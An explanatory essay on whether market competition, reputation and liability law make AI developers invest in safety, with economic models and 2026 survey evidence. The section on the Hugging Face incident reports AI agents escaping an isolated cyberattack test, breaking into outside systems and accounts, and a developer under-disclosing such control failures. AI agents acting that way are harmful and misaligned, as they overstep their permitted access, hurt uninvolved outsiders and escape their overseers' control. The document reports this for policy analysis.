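# Do competitive AI markets produce safety when computing power is concentrated and companies shape the rules?

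## What would it take for a market to make AI safe?

Market self-regulation is the idea that buyers, sellers, prices and reputation keep conduct acceptable without government rules. Applied to artificial intelligence, the argument is that customers who buy access to AI models avoid those that fail them, so careless companies lose sales to careful ones and every company has a selfish reason to take care. Critics reply that competition pushes companies to rush and neglect safety, that a few companies hold most of the computing power, and that the largest companies help write the rules that are supposed to restrain them.

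Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity that companies use to train and run AI models. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable models of the day, or models close to them. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers its own regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's interests.

### Three kinds of safety

Whether the argument works depends a good deal on who gets hurt. Buyer harm falls on the customer. For example, an accountancy firm pays for an AI model, the model invents a deduction, and the firm files a false tax return. Outsider harm falls on people who had no part in the sale. Suppose a fraudster subscribes to a voice-cloning service and rings a pensioner in her grandson's voice. The fraudster got what he paid for, and the person harmed was not a customer. Catastrophe is damage too large for any firm to repay, such as when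 a model gives a small group the help it needs to make and release a pathogen that kills millions.

Developers have more reason to prevent harm to their customers than harm to outsiders, as an example with invented figures shows. A developer has 1,000 business customers and could run an extra round of testing for $50,000. If the testing spares each customer $80 of expected losses, and the customers know it, the developer can charge each of them up to $80 more and make up to $30,000 after paying for the test. If the test instead spares strangers $80,000 and customers nothing, it prevents the same total loss, but nobody will pay the developer for it. Economists call the strangers' loss an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so does not enter its price. The usual moral case for exchange, according to the encyclopedia entry *Markets and Economic Theory*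 (2013), is that both parties come out better off in expected terms. That case covers the voice-cloning company and the fraudster who buys its service, but not the pensioner he defrauds.

### From Adam Smith to the welfare theorem

The idea goes back at least to Adam Smith, who wrote in *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations* (1776) that a person investing for his own gain is often "led by an invisible hand" to serve a public end he did not intend. Smith was discussing import restrictions and where people put their capital, and he claimed only that this happens "frequently". The phrase is part of an attack on merchants who had been able to "capture the legislation", in the words of AdamSmithWorks' *Guidebook to the Wealth of Nations*.

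A less famous passage, in the part of the book headed *Inequalities by the Policy of Europe*, is much closer to product safety. Smith argued there that customers keep a workman honest, because the fear of losing their business "restrains his frauds and corrects his negligence".

In the twentieth century, Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu gave the intuition a mathematical form, the first fundamental theorem of welfare economics. It states that, under certain conditions, a market in equilibrium is Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody can become better off without somebody else becoming worse off. Starr (2012), in *Welfare economics and the scope of markets*, remarks that the theorem "agrees with Adam Smith". Vilks, in *The Late and Tragic Triumph of an Economic Myth*, written 250 years after Smith's book, argues that the triumph of this way of thinking contributed to the political neglect of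 pollution, the standard example of an externality.

Some accidents still happen in an efficient market, because a developer stops spending on precautions once the next dollar would prevent less than a dollar's worth of harm. Customers who can pay little for safety may also get little of it.

Real markets always fall short of the conditions to some extent, and economists also disagree about what follows when they do. The Marginal Revolution blog post *The First Fundamental Theorem of Welfare Economics* (2007) points out that the conditions are sufficient for efficiency, not necessary. When one is missing, the theorem no longer proves that the market is efficient, but it doesn't prove that the market fails either, let alone that a government would do better. *The Invisible Hand and Modern Welfare Economics* (Stiglitz, 1991) reviews a less favorable result that Stiglitz reached with Bruce Greenwald.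 Where information is imperfect and some markets are missing, the outcome is not efficient even in a constrained sense, meaning that a planner working under the same limits could in principle improve on it. An actual government may lack the skill or the will to do so. The two positions are compatible, and together they imply that the answer depends on evidence about each condition in the industry at hand.

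### The conditions

The theorem assumes competitive sellers, informed buyers and no externalities. Real markets lack the model's perfect information and complete prices, so courts and reputation have to partly make up for them. Arguments about real markets therefore also assume that firms can pay for damage and have reputations worth keeping, and that rule-makers are honest.

- Many sellers and free entry. Without them an unhappy customer has nowhere else to go, and carelessness costs the seller little. Smith saw this in towns where a guild held the exclusive right to a trade and customers had to employ its members "let them behave well or ill"; for tolerable work, he advised, go to the suburbs.
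- Informed buyers. If customers cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one, they will not pay extra for care, and the careful developer bears the cost for nothing. Smith thought that the sterling mark on silver plate protected buyers far better than any law on apprenticeships, because buyers actually looked at it.
- No externalities. When part of the damage falls on strangers, the seller leaves that part out of its sums, and buyers have no reason to put it back.
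- Firms that can pay for the harm they do. Courts can return a stranger's loss to the company that caused it, but a company worth $10 billion that does $1 trillion of damage can lose only $10 billion, so its owners have money at stake in a hundredth of the harm.
- Repeated dealing that makes reputation valuable. A seller who does not expect to need the customer again, or who expects to dominate the market before the bad news gets out, gains by skimping now.
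- Rule-makers independent of the sellers. Competition law, liability law and disclosure rules hold up the other conditions, and sellers who steer those rules can weaken all of them at once. Smith complained of manufacturers grown so strong that they "intimidate the legislature", a line quoted in *Adam Smith’s Relevance for 1976*.

The conditions on this list cover the three kinds of safety unevenly. Rival sellers, informed buyers and valuable reputations can in principle deal with buyer harm on their own. They do little for the pensioner, who depends on courts, solvent firms and whoever writes the law. For catastrophe, the condition about paying fails by definition, however many sellers there are and however well informed their customers. The only motive left is the fear that a company's owners and staff have for themselves and their families. That fear is real, but it doesn't come from the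 market, and it reflects only a small fraction of what everyone else stands to lose.

The conditions can also conflict. A company has reason to protect its reputation only if it expects future sales to be profitable, and free entry tends to compete that profit away. More generally, meeting one condition while another remains unmet can make matters worse, which economists call the theory of the second best. If ten new companies enter the voice-cloning business, the price falls, the service improves, and more pensioners get scam calls. So it isn't safe to prescribe more competition without knowing which of the other conditions hold.

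### Rules that sellers write for themselves

People often use "self-regulation" for two arrangements that have little in common. One is market self-regulation, as when a hospital drops an AI supplier after a run of bad answers. The other is industry self-regulation, in which firms set and enforce their own rules, alone or through a joint body. Examples include a developer's published promise to test each model before release and a testing standard that several developers agree on.

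Smith praised customers as a check on bad conduct and distrusted trade bodies. The guilds of his day, which he called corporations, claimed to govern their trades for the good of the public. In *Inequalities by the Policy of Europe* he called that claim baseless and went through their bye-laws. A master cutler in Sheffield could have only one apprentice at a time. London's silk weavers limited every master to two soon after they formed a corporation. Apprenticeships usually lasted seven years, which the guilds could defend as a guarantee of skill. Smith answered that bad work is generally sold because of fraud rather than inability, and that no length of training prevents fraud. The bye-laws did keep newcomers out and prices up. This is why he said that when people of the same trade meet, even for fun, their talk usually turns into "a conspiracy against the public" or a scheme for charging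 more.

He also observed that a voluntary agreement among traders needs every trader's consent and lasts only as long as they all continue to agree, whereas a corporation can bind the minority by majority vote and fine those who disobey. The same power could therefore enforce a shared safety rule or a price-fixing agreement, and an outsider may find it hard to tell which one a group is enforcing.

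Adam Smith thought customers disciplined workmen better than guilds did. His bad workman cheats the person who hired him, so Smith had no cause to consider harm to anyone else. Customers have good reason to punish a supplier that cheats them, but much less reason to punish one that harms other people. For that kind of harm, it is unclear whether customers or a trade body would discipline firms better, and a rule that the firms set for themselves might be better than nothing.

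### Counting sellers

The usual measure of whether a market has many sellers is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* defines it as the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share of the market. For example, if four firms have 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, the squares are 1,600, 900, 400 and 100, and the index is 3,000. A monopolist scores 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. Squaring gives larger firms extra weight, so the firm with 40 percent of the market accounts for more than half of the index in this example.

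American competition authorities regard a market with an index above 1,800 as highly concentrated, and they presume that a merger there is harmful if it adds more than 100 points. If the two smallest of the four firms merged, the shares would become 40, 30 and 30, and the index would rise to 3,400, so the deal would well exceed the thresholds. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), the authorities adopted these thresholds in their 2023 merger guidelines, replacing the 2010 thresholds of 2,500 and 200 and returning to the 1992 levels. Even a merger between two of seven equal firms would be presumed harmful, because it would raise the index from about 1,430 to about 1,840. The Trump administration kept the guidelines, though Covington's *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2025) expressed doubt that officials would use every theory in them. Lawyers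 still cited them in Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), a review of the third quarter of that year.

The index depends on how one defines the market, and it leaves out ties between markets, such as a chip maker's stake in a company that trains models. It also doesn't measure how carefully companies behave, so a high score is evidence only that customers have few alternatives.

### Why quality can be wrong in an ordinary market

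A seller may choose the wrong level of quality even when buyers know exactly what they are getting and nobody else is at risk. *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (Spence, 1975) attributes this to prices, which don't show how much committed customers, whom Spence called inframarginal, value an improvement. A monopolist that charges everyone the same price sets quality to suit the marginal buyer, who is only just willing to buy, but the welfare of buyers as a group depends on how much the average buyer values quality.

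Suppose that one company sells an AI service to a hospital, a law firm and a shop, which would pay at most $1,400, $1,200 and $1,000 for it, and that serving them costs nothing. The company earns the most by charging $1,000 and selling to all three, for $3,000. It could add a safety feature at a one-off cost of $600. The feature is worth $600 to the hospital, $300 to the law firm and $100 to the shop, so together they would gain $1,000, more than the feature costs. But to keep the shop as a customer, the company can raise its price only to $1,100, which brings in an extra $300, less than the cost of the feature. Dropping the shop and charging the other two $1,500 brings in nothing extra, so the company leaves the feature out.

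Let P(x, q) be the highest price at which x buyers will buy a product of quality q. If the number of buyers stays the same, a small improvement in quality raises the monopolist's revenue by x · ∂P(x, q)/∂q, which is the last buyer's extra willingness to pay multiplied by the number of buyers. The total benefit to buyers is the sum of ∂P(v, q)/∂q for v from 1 to x. The two amounts are equal only when the last buyer values the improvement as much as the average buyer does.

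A company can also supply too much safety. If the hospital and the law firm in the example instead had their own safeguards and valued the feature at $100 each, while the shop had none and valued it at $300, the company could charge all three $1,300 and collect an extra $900. It would then spend the $600 on a feature worth only $500 to its customers. Whether AI developers would supply too little or too much safety for this reason depends on who their marginal customers are. If those are casual subscribers who would barely notice losing the service, and the committed customers are hospitals and banks, developers are more likely to supply too little.

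Spence modelled a single seller, but adding a few rivals may not solve the problem. Each company then focuses on the customers most ready to switch, who may care far more about speed or price than the average customer does. Charging customers different prices helps, because the hospital can then pay for what it wants. Free entry helps more. In the first version of the example, the hospital and the law firm would together pay $900 for a feature that costs $600, so if starting a company is cheap, a newcomer will sell it to them. But entering may not be worthwhile for a newcomer that must first train a whole model or rent one from the company it hopes to undercut.

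A regulator who wants to correct the seller's choice lacks the same information. The regulator needs to know the average value that all buyers place on quality, and Spence pointed out that this is hard to find out because the market price does not reveal it. He suggested that rate-of-return regulation, which limits a firm's profit to a set percentage of the capital it has invested, might be attractive where the firm chooses quality as well as price.

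## Do customers reward AI developers for safety?

The case for market self-regulation is strongest where the product's failures hurt the customer. A hospital whose AI model gives patients bad advice has to deal with complaints and perhaps lawsuits, so it has good reason to switch to a model that does the same work with fewer failures.

*The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive* (Frazier, 2026) makes this argument for frontier models. Frazier, who runs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, expects large companies to prefer the demonstrably safer of two equally capable models, and insurers and company boards to look into a model's risks before anyone signs a contract. He suggests that corporate leaders may be slower to adopt xAI's model Grok than comparably capable versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT. For safety to be rewarded, he argues, buyers must understand the risks and have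 a range of models that differ in safety, capability and price. He concedes that consumers are far from having that range, because OpenAI has about 60 percent of the consumer market.

Two founders of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, say much the same. Daniela Amodei told an audience at Stanford that "it's actually really good for business to be safe," according to The Stanford Daily's *Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei urges students to combine innovation with responsibility*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, argues in TIME's *Inside Anthropic* that the way the company competes can start a "race to the top" on safety. Both have an interest in the claim, since Anthropic sells itself as the careful developer. Daniela Amodei also acknowledged at Stanford that more capable models had created a new tension over how fast to release them.

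### Why a seller might keep its promises

*The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) gives the standard account of how reputation disciplines a seller. It assumes a market with no courts, where managers place no value on honesty and buyers discover a product's quality only after paying for it. If a seller cheats one customer, every customer knows by the next period and refuses to deal with that seller again.

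The threat of losing customers isn't enough to keep sellers honest at the ordinary competitive price. At that price, a seller of good products only just covers its costs, so it earns nothing extra from future sales. It cheats because it loses nothing when customers leave. Buyers foresee this and pay only for the minimum quality they can check beforehand, so nobody supplies the better product.

Klein and Leffler's solution is a higher price. If honest sellers earn a premium every year, a seller that cheats gives up all later premiums for one year's gain. Let H be the yearly profit from honest dealing, C the profit from a single year of cheating, and r the interest rate. The present value of honesty is H/r and that of cheating is C/(1 + r), so the seller stays honest if C/H is less than (1 + r)/r. At an interest rate of 5 percent, cheating pays only if it brings in more than 21 times a year's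 honest profit.

Suppose an AI developer earns $10 million a year by testing its models properly. It could instead skip the tests, claim to have done them, and make $100 million in the year before its customers found out and left. At 5 percent interest, testing is worth $200 million today and cheating about $95 million, so the developer does the tests. If a price war cuts annual profit by $8 million in both cases, testing is worth only $40 million and cheating about $88 million. The developer now makes more by cheating because it has less future profit to lose, even though customers are just as ready to leave as before.

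High profits attract newcomers, whose competition would normally push the price back down. Klein and Leffler argue that firms spend the premium on things they can't resell, such as advertising, and that a firm that cheats loses the value of that spending. An AI developer's brand fits this description well. Its chips fit less well, because a disgraced developer could rent them out.

The premium needed to deter cheating also rises if news of cheating spreads slowly or if new, uninformed customers keep arriving, both of which seem likely in AI. If customers never find out about the cheating, no premium is high enough to deter it.

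### What buyers can see

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses the second-hand car market to explain what happens when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. Buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one offer a price based on average quality, so owners of good cars refuse to sell, and the average quality of the cars on sale falls.

The same could happen with AI models. Suppose a business would pay $1,000 for access to a carefully tested model, which costs $850 to supply, and $600 for a carelessly tested one, which costs $500. If half of the models on sale are carefully tested and the business cannot tell which, it will offer at most about $800. Careful developers would lose $50 on each sale, so they would stop testing or leave the market. The business and a careful developer could have shared a gain of $150, but that sale never takes place.

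How badly this affects AI depends on the property. A customer can see within a few days how fast a model is and how often it refuses reasonable requests. Errors also become apparent if somebody checks the work. Zhang (2025) argues in *Nirvana AI Governance* that self-regulation sometimes works well, especially where ordinary users can see the improvement.

Rare failures are much harder to see. If a model makes a dangerous mistake once in 100,000 answers, a clinic that asks it 1,000 questions a month will encounter the mistake about once every eight years, and can't practically distinguish that model from one that makes the mistake half as often. A hospital chain that asks a million questions a month will encounter it about ten times a month. Large customers can therefore learn things about a model's safety that small customers can't, though small customers benefit if the large ones share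 what they learn.

Customers have almost no way to tell, even after years of using a product, how well a developer protects its models from theft or how thoroughly it checked whether they would help someone make a pathogen.

Customers also miss information that they could look up. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. More than 80 percent were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but roughly 60 percent did not know whether their own assistant trained on those conversations. People who did know used more privacy tools, and this difference was larger than the one associated with an extra point of concern on a five-point scale. Zou concludes that people fail to protect themselves because they lack information, not concern. The survey can't prove this, since people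 who care more may also read more policies, but it fits Akerlof's account. It also suggests that publishing safety information, which Frazier expects to help buyers, will do little for those who never read it.

### Businesses that buy AI to serve their own customers

Many buyers of AI use it to serve their own customers, and they suffer when it misbehaves. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models how this affects spending on safety. In the paper's model, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency is fined or its reputation suffers. Both the provider and the agencies can make such accidents rarer by paying for more safety training.

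They act in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to do.
2. Each agency bargains separately with the provider over the fee for access.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add for its own use.
4. The agencies decide how much to sell, and demand determines the price.

Everybody anticipates the later steps, so Tsoy solves the model backwards. At step 3, let x be the total amount of safety training behind an agency's chatbot, measured in data points. Accidents add b/x^β to the cost of each unit the agency sells, so more training means a lower cost. The agency minimises its total loss from accidents and training, A · b/x^β + λ · x. One more data point costs λ and saves β · b · A/x^(1+β). The agency stops where the two are equal, which gives its target:

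k_m = (β · b · A/λ)^(1/(1+β))

- β is how quickly accidents become rarer as safety training increases.
- b is how much avoidable accidents add to the cost of each unit when x is 1, the level at which neither side has done any extra training.
- A is how much profit the agency loses for each unit of increase in its costs.
- λ is the price of one more data point of safety training.

The provider's training counts towards the target, but for less than the agency's own data, because it doesn't fit any agency's business exactly. If the provider's level of training is n, it counts as n^ρ of the agency's own data points, where ρ is between 0 and 1. With ρ at 0.5, for example, 64 of the provider's points count as 8. The agency adds the remaining k_m − n^ρ points, or none if n^ρ already reaches the target.

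Tsoy finds that competing agencies aim for more safety than would maximise industry profits. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals. The agency gains from those sales, but the industry as a whole does not, because they only move from one firm to another. With five agencies, β at 1, and services that are moderately close substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), the formulas give a safety target about 1.5 times the level that maximises industry profits.

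This favors competition, but it doesn't mean the agencies do enough. Tsoy also compares their target with the level that maximises industry profits and consumers' benefits together. Their target exceeds that level only when there are enough agencies and their services are similar enough. In the example with five agencies, it falls slightly short. The comparison also leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers.

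The provider may also invest too little. It pays for its training before it bargains over fees, so it collects only part of what the training is worth to the agencies. The agencies could all gain by jointly paying for more, but each bargains alone. If the fee is a fixed subscription, the two sides bargain equally well, and ρ is 0.5, the provider chooses a quarter of the training that would be best for the industry, as long as the agencies are still adding training of their own. In that case the chatbots are no less safe, because the agencies make up the difference, but the agencies pay more. The provider's choice determines the level of safety only once its own training exceeds the agencies' target.

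This is why the number of agencies has a mixed effect. The table applies Tsoy's formulas to invented values. β is 1, ρ and substitutability are both 0.5, bargaining is equal, and fees are subscriptions. A data point costs the provider and the agencies the same, and the market is just large enough for two agencies to have a target of 6.5.

| Competing agencies | Provider's contribution | Added by each agency | Total for each chatbot |
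|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| 20 | 3.8 | 0 | 3.8 |
| 50 | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |

As agencies enter the market, each one sells less and has less to gain from avoiding accidents, so its target falls. The provider has more customers who benefit from the same training, so it does more. In this example the total falls until there are about 15 agencies, after which the provider does everything and the total slowly rises.

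Tsoy excludes catastrophes and considers only smaller errors that become rarer in a regular way with more training. In the main model, the provider is not liable for accidents. In a separate analysis of liability, Tsoy finds that moving part of the agencies' existing liability to the provider changes only the fee, which rises to cover it. Adding new liability increases safety spending if training can prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise, it may reduce that spending because it makes the business less profitable.

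The model covers competition between firms that use AI, so its results don't carry over easily to competition between developers. Tsoy also sketches a version with several providers, in which fees fall and safety investment stays the same, but it assumes that switching providers is costly. Without switching costs, providers would compete on price until they earned nothing from their customers, and Klein and Leffler would expect a provider in that position to cheat. The sketch also omits any reward for releasing an AI model first.

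In the formula, the agency's target also depends on who bears the harm. If accidents hurt only strangers who cannot sue and whom customers never hear about, both b and the target are zero. Tsoy assumes that accidents cost the firm money, but whether customers actually punish firms for accidents is an empirical question.

### What consumers say they would pay for

Zou's survey included an experiment on this. Each respondent made six choices, each time picking one of two hypothetical subscription plans or neither. The plans varied at random in price, whether people at the company read users' conversations, whether the company trained its models on those conversations, and whether answers contained sponsored content. Zou could then put a dollar value on each feature by comparing its effect on respondents' choices with the effect of a one-dollar difference in price.

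Users would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers out of their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to keep their data out of training. For highly sensitive tasks, they would pay $15.24 to avoid human review. These amounts are substantial, but the plans were hypothetical, and people are willing to pay more in hypothetical choices than in real ones. Only 18 percent of respondents had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Price was the main reason for 38 percent of plan choices, more than any other factor.

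*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) also found demand for protection, in an experiment where participants bid for a label guaranteeing that their data would not leak. The average bid was close to the guarantee's theoretical value. People who chose personalised AI bid more than that value, although theory predicted that they would pay less than people who avoided personalised AI. The label was always accurate, but real labels may not be. In both experiments participants could see exactly what protection they were getting, so the results show how buyers might behave if somebody solved Akerlof's problem for them.

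Both experiments also concern the buyer's own privacy. They give no reason to think people would pay $11.20 a month to protect a stranger from fraud, let alone to make a pandemic slightly less likely.

General trust in AI seems to bring in customers without raising the amount they will pay. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey about AI agents, found that people with greater trust in AI were more likely to name a positive monthly price for a service (odds ratio 1.52). Among those who would pay something, trust was not significantly related to the amount. The survey measured trust in AI as a whole, which all developers share. If a scandal at one company makes people wary of AI, its rivals lose customers too, and the company bears only part of the loss. Klein and Leffler noted the same problem in markets where buyers can't tell which firm made a product.

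Trust in a particular developer doesn't guarantee sales either. Among respondents to Zou's survey who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT for trustworthiness, 59 percent put Claude higher. Yet 58 percent of users had ChatGPT as their main assistant, and 7 percent had Claude. Claude did much better in coding, with a third of users, but probably more because it codes well than because of safety. Its reputation for trustworthiness might still help, since 34 percent of its users had a paid plan, compared with 18 percent of Google Gemini's. But 32 percent of ChatGPT's users also had one, so that reputation can't explain much of the difference.

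Trust was also higher among people who used Claude: 76 percent of them ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41 percent of those who knew of it but did not use it. Zou points out that the survey doesn't show whether using an assistant creates trust or whether people who already trust it choose to use it. If use does create trust, a developer earns it mainly through what users see.

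### Business customers and investors

Companies should be better than individual subscribers at judging safety. They can test a model on their own work, have lawyers read the contract, and ask the developer difficult questions. A Fortune article about Anthropic's success with large companies used the heading "Safety leads to sales".

Most of the evidence that customers reward safety comes from the companies selling AI. Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI* quotes Amodei as saying, "No one says 'we want a less safe product'." That is true of almost any product, and it leaves open how much speed or capability a company would give up for more safety. The article also reports that more than 300,000 startups, developers and companies use Claude, but the number of users doesn't show why they chose it. Some may have wanted the safest model and others the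 one that was best at programming. Fortune's *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (February 2026) covered Dario Amodei's own account of balancing safety against commercial pressure, which he would hardly need to do if safety always increased sales.

A company buying a model may also define safety narrowly. A bank wants a model that keeps its data confidential and doesn't insult its clients, and it may pay well for both. It has much less commercial reason to care whether the same model helps people write malware to use against others. The people who use a model also often didn't choose it, so an office worker who finds it unreliable can complain but can't cancel the contract. In Zou's survey, employers or schools provided 72 percent of the paid plans for Microsoft's Copilot.

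Contracts would provide better evidence. If two developers offered models of similar price and ability, and one had a serious safety failure, a researcher could compare how many customers each kept over the following year. Total revenue is a poor substitute, particularly in a fast-growing industry. Suppose a developer's revenue was going to rise by 60 percent in a year, but after a failure it rises by only 40 percent. The developer has lost an eighth of the revenue it would have had, but it still grew quickly. Annual contracts delay the effect further. Growth after an incident therefore doesn't prove that customers are indifferent, and a fall in revenue doesn't prove that they care, since a competitor may have released a better model the same month.

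Share prices react faster, and researchers can compare a company's shares with the rest of the market in the days after bad news. But this only works for publicly traded companies, and the share price of a company like Google mostly reflects businesses other than AI models. A fall would also be ambiguous, because investors may fear fines and lawsuits as much as lost customers.

The Stanford Daily reports that Anthropic delayed releasing its most capable model over cybersecurity concerns. This shows that a developer will sometimes put off sales for the sake of safety, but not that customers rewarded it. The 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems are a hard test of whether customers discipline developers, because the victims were outsiders and the break-ins showed customers how capable the agents were. A company that renewed its contract afterwards might care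 a great deal about safety but have concluded that its own systems were not at risk.

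## Who pays when AI harms people who never bought it?

When an AI product harms someone other than its buyer, neither the seller nor the buyer has a financial reason to prevent the harm unless the law creates one. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of research written with guidance from more than 100 experts, treats this as a market failure. One of its examples is someone using a model to make sexual images of a real person without her consent. The psychological and social harm falls on the person in the pictures rather than on the developer or the user.

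Bengio and colleagues add that companies have even less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Suppose fraudsters use a voice-cloning service to take $300 from each of 10,000 pensioners. The total loss is $3 million, but hardly any of the pensioners would hire a lawyer over $300, and few could find out which company's model produced the voice.

### The Hugging Face incident

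In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI (2026) said it ran the test without the filters that normally block such activity so it could measure the models' full ability, and that the test environment was supposed to be isolated. The agents got out onto the internet and took answers to the test from Hugging Face's database. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to a complaint by the state of California summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

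Hugging Face had to contain the intrusion and work out what had happened. It found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. The agents had also used four accounts on four other online services. None of these people or companies had agreed to take part in the test. OpenAI, which had chosen to run it, said the incident did not affect its customers' data or the availability of its service, so a customer who cared only about the product had no reason to leave. The model mainly responsible had no customers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes it as a research model for internal use only.

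Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power to build better defences, and for full records of what the agents had done. OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026). Delangue later told CNN that the companies were having good talks and that he did not want to sue. A Russian account of the interview, *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026), reported that his firm of about 200 people had neither the resources nor the desire for a long court fight with a large AI developer. Neither company appears to have announced a payment since.

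After the incident, OpenAI accepted slower research in exchange for stricter controls, brought in outside investigators, and later paused training of its latest models. In September it also committed $1 billion to cyberdefence, ten times what Delangue requested. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) describes the commitment as AI tools, training and technical help, first for operators of essential services in the United States. But OpenAI chose the amount and the recipients, and the money doesn't compensate anybody for the break-in.

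### How liability returns the cost

Liability law is meant to make companies pay for the harm they cause outsiders. Under strict liability, a company pays no matter how careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care.

In the earlier example, a $50,000 test would spare strangers $80,000 of losses but bring the developer nothing from customers. If the strangers can sue and win, the developer saves $80,000 by testing, so it runs the test even if it doesn't care about the strangers or know who they are.

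This works only if victims sue. If half of them never do, the test saves the developer only $40,000, so it again skips the test. Some victims can't afford a lawyer, and others never learn what happened. California alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but admitted to more than 80 when talking to investigators. Some of the 80 may have harmed nobody, but people can't sue over a break-in they don't know about.

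### When the harm is larger than the company

Even a perfect court can't collect money that a company doesn't have. A person or firm is judgment-proof if it can't pay in full what a court might order. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, showed that such a firm takes too little care because it treats any loss greater than its assets as equal to its assets.

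Suppose an AI developer worth $20 billion has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. A precaution costing $300 million a year would halve that chance. Expected annual harm would fall from $1 billion to $500 million, so society would gain well over what the precaution costs. But the developer can lose at most $20 billion, so under strict liability its expected annual payments would fall only from $200 million to $100 million. The developer would therefore decline to spend $300 million to save $100 million.

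More generally, let c be the yearly cost of a precaution, d the reduction in the yearly chance of an accident, H the harm and W the value of the firm. The precaution is worthwhile for society if d · H is greater than c. Under strict liability, the firm takes it only if d times the smaller of H and W is greater than c. In the example, d is half a percentage point, so the firm must be worth more than $60 billion to take the precaution.

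Negligence can do better, as Shavell also found, because a firm that takes reasonable care is not liable even for the accidents that still happen. If a court would regard the precaution as reasonable care, taking it removes the whole 1 percent chance of having to pay, so a firm worth more than $30 billion will take it.

| Value of the firm | Saved under strict liability | Saved under negligence | Does it spend $300 million? |
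|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $100 million | $200 million | No |
| $40 billion | $200 million | $400 million | Only under negligence |
| $80 billion | $400 million | $800 million | Yes |
| $500 billion | $500 million | $1 billion | Yes |

Investors now value the largest developers at hundreds of billions of dollars, so these companies could lose the full $100 billion and would take the precaution under either rule. Their growth has made liability a stronger deterrent for harm of this size. It is a weaker one for a small developer or a subsidiary with few assets of its own. The advantage of negligence also depends on whether a court can determine what reasonable care was. That is hard because, as Bengio and colleagues find, harms are difficult to trace to particular design choices and much information about companies' risk management isn't public.

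A high valuation also doesn't guarantee that victims will receive compensation. Most of an AI company's value rests on profits that investors expect in the future, and a disaster could wipe out much of it. If an accident reduces a firm's value from $500 billion to $50 billion, the owners' loss helps with deterrence, but victims with $100 billion of losses could recover at most half.

No developer is worth enough to pay for a catastrophe. Suppose that a model has a 0.01 percent yearly chance of helping to cause a pandemic that does $100 trillion of damage, roughly what the whole world produces in a year. Halving that chance is worth $5 billion a year to society. Under strict liability, it is worth only $100 million a year to a developer valued at $2 trillion, one fiftieth as much, because the developer can't lose more than it is worth. The developer will still take cheap precautions, such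 as a filter that costs $20 million a year, but it will reject a $1 billion programme that halves the risk, even though the benefit to society exceeds the cost. A pandemic might also leave few working courts to hear the claims.

Law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way around this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would award punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss, when an accident of ordinary size reveals that the developer also risked a much larger one. The company would then pay for the catastrophic risk while it still could. The Hugging Face break-in seems like a natural candidate because its direct damage was modest and it showed that agents could leave a test environment and attack outsiders. However, somebody would first have to claim damages, and the court would then have to estimate the chance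 of a disaster that has never happened.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

In the first lawsuit over the incident, filed on 29 September 2026, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI for an order barring the company and its agents from accessing other people's computers without permission. It did not claim damages, and Hugging Face is not a party. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, decided that "somebody" should sue after Hugging Face indicated that it would not and Nvidia agreed to buy it. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) explains that LASST, which does not claim to have been hacked, bases its right to sue on the staff time and money it diverted to deal with the incident.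 OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

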